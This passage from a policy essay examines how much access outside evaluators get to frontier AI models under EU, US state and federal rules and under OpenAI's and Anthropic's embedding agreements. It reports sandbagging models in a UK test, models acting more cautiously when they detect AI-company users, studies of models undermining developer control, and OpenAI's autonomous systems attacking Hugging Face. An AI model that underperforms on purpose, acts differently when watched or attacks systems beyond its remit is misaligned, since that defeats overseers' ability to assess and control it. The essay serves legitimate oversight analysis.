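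The code's weak point is the phrase "as appropriate", because one developer could give outsiders gradients, another could give them only queries, and both could say they had followed the code. The developer makes the first judgement, and the AI Office can challenge it. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels that would make the wording more precise. Five months after the act's duties for general-purpose models began, they still knew of no pilot of white-box access to a closed model, so the code's mention of gradients had apparently not yet changed the access outsiders got.

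The code covers helpful-only models, fine-tuning and gradients, so strict enforcement by the AI Office could still close more of the gaps in a worst-case estimate than any other current policy.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives outside evaluators no right of access. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by stating that none were.

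The law mentions weights only as something to protect. The framework must describe how the developer keeps unreleased weights from being altered or stolen. This is relevant to how likely theft is, but not to how much harm a thief could do.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects some employees who report dangers. These rules could indirectly improve published estimates. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, gets a dangerous score, and publishes only the much lower score from ordinary queries as its estimate of the overall risk. An employee who knows about both tests could report the omission. But a developer that never runs the fine-tuning test has no such result to conceal, so the law does little to get developers to run it.

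New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's law in most respects, but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report critical safety incidents. It requires developers to publish a framework but doesn't give evaluators a right to test the model. Incident reports can show that an earlier risk estimate was too low, but only after an incident has occurred.

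Illinois's SB 315 goes further. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much these audits improve worst-case estimates will depend on whether auditors test the models or mainly check that the company followed its own framework. Auditors who read the internal test reports could at least find out whether the developer ever tested its model without safeguards, which outsiders often can't tell.

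Annual audits are also too infrequent for the pace of AI development. Leading developers release several models a year, so a developer could release a model just after one audit and its successor before the next.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

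The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the standards are ready, and could sign contracts that give the auditors too little access to check what the standards later require. Internal controls are a company's own procedures, such as rules on who may copy the weights or approve a release. Standards for these controls could make theft less likely and stop employees from ignoring a bad test result, but they would do little to improve the risk estimate unless they also specified how to test a model and with what access.

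OpenAI says its November agreements with outside evaluators are a way of meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible. If so, the accord has already given evaluators more access than the state laws have, although the companies can withdraw from it more easily.

### What government institutes get by agreement

The US and UK governments test closed models through agreements with developers. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement did not mention weights, gradients or fine-tuning. The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' cooperation.

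In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed both government institutes among its outside testers, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said outside assessors received early versions of its o3 model as well as the candidates for final release. Early versions give testers more time, though the final version may differ.

The institutes have also received details of the filters around some models, but neither can require deeper access. A developer that dislikes a result, or is in a hurry to release, can offer less access next time.

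Private evaluators work under similar agreements. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside tests of GPT-5 that covered hacking, planning laboratory work, deception and autonomy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers shared their most capable internal models, unedited reasoning traces, and much private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what confidential information could appear in the public one. The exercise covered companies rather than single releases, so it could include models the public had never used.

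### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, several company leaders promised evaluators much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models so that work on their risks could keep up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to check that any slowdown was real. In *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Nolan (2026) reports that the arrangement at Anthropic is meant to be permanent.

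Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei promised evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic kept the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not to remove a finding because it was unfavourable. A company's risk team can presumably fine-tune its models, so this access should be enough to estimate the worst that someone who stole the weights could do. However, the pledge doesn't list fine-tuning or gradients, and much depends on what each evaluator asks for.

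Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar pledge the same day. The pledge followed news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Apollo Research says tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September 18, sets out what would make such evaluations credible. Its more than 100 signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter calls for evaluators who are not owned or governed by AI companies, have no other significant business with them, and receive no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks each company to take in several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs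 want full access* (2026) lists further conditions, including the same access to systems, data and tools as an internal assessor, access to the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation.

OpenAI published its own terms four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they consist of four areas of work and seven principles, one of which gives companies time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is reasonable for a working jailbreak, since publishing it early would help attackers, but harder to justify for a finding that needs no secrecy, such as that nobody had fine-tuned a model to test its dangerous abilities.

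### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce that cover monitoring systems, code, training data and saved versions of models. A saved version contains a full set of weights, but evaluators with access to one may only be able to run it. OpenAI's general list of resources doesn't include gradients or fine-tuning.

METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample replies from saved versions of the model, read training records and run experiments to draw out behaviour that the company's own tests missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. Comparing the model at different points in training, instead of seeing only the finished product, could help METR find some of the behaviour that would otherwise stay hidden.

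Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether training encourages this. It plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee mentioned an old internal test with a much higher danger score, Apollo might have to repeat the test before it could report the result. Apollo may still say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

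Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's study of the models' internals looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. If so, the study is hard to reconcile with the open letter's condition on business ties, although it could still lead to better tests.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms, which makes it possible to compare them with the letter.

| Condition in the open letter | Terms of the Transluce pilot |
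|---|---|
| The same access as an internal assessor | Six weeks with a handful of models, reasoning traces and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| No reward that depends on the findings | No payment, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Freedom to publish | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
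| Access to the board | Transluce can take disputes to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee, which also gets the unredacted findings |
| Openness about the terms of access | Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

The agreement is strong on payment, openness and access to the board, but weak on access to models. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The restriction on internal-only models matters for worst-case estimates because a company's most capable model may be unreleased. The public would learn nothing from the pilot about what a thief could do with that model, though the board's committee might.

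### The dispute over scope

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

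OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation. It said it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and share what it learns. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming information they pick up informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was opening "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

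The agreements give outsiders more access than they usually got when testing a nearly finished model, and no law forced OpenAI to sign them. But a lack of standards doesn't explain why this access is so much narrower than an employee's, since Altman had already named one. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, which will show whether the pilots lead to more access.

Conversations and messages can give evaluators information for a worst-case estimate that model access can't. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors may need weights but primarily need access to people. An employee can say which fine-tuning settings worked best or which test nobody had time to finish.

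### GovAI's case and the limits of access

GovAI makes the broadest case for placing evaluators inside companies. Its researchers argue that the risks from advanced models depend heavily on how developers use and control them internally, and that tests through an outside interface can't show this. They recommend starting now by assessing how the company monitors its internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intend. They want continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

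OpenAI's agreements closely follow this advice on subject but not on duration, because pilots of six weeks and four months are far from continuous. GovAI's three starting areas also omit how much a fine-tuned model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network, which is the central question in most misuse estimates. An evaluator could therefore do everything GovAI recommends and still have no estimate of what someone who stole the weights could do. The same evaluators could add that test later, so this gap is not a reason to reject the approach.

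Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the problem of ensuring that outside access produces useful results. The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game shows why this is hard, since the team had the weights from the start but caught one of the sandbaggers only after fine-tuning it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the new arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings. Apollo proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or disprove. For a worst-case estimate, a developer might claim that no fine-tuning within a stated budget raises a model's hacking score above a stated level.

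Working inside a company can also distort the evidence. In August, Transluce found that leading models behaved differently on the same task depending on who the user appeared to be, and tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but evaluators inside a company should still check whether their prompts or accounts reveal where they work. Otherwise they could underestimate what an outsider would get from the same model.

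Evaluators may also adapt to the company they work in. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that seating auditors among employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". AEF-1, the standard that Transluce will use to report its working conditions, may not fully address this. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also points out that evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to go easy on the company. A law that guaranteed access would weaken that incentive, which is an advantage of Article 92 over any private agreement.

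Developers have good reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that many developers hesitate to grant deep access because outside access can conflict with security. It adds that evaluators need privacy too, since a developer that sees the test questions could train its model on them. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is sensible for people who will work with unreleased models. A company could also use such screening to keep out a critic, so publishing the number of people refused and the general reasons would help.

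Secrecy is a weaker reason for leaving out fine-tuning tests. Evaluators who already work on a company's machines could fine-tune a model there without removing the weights. The company could redact the training examples, since they might help an attacker, and still let the evaluators publish the score, the budget and whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out.
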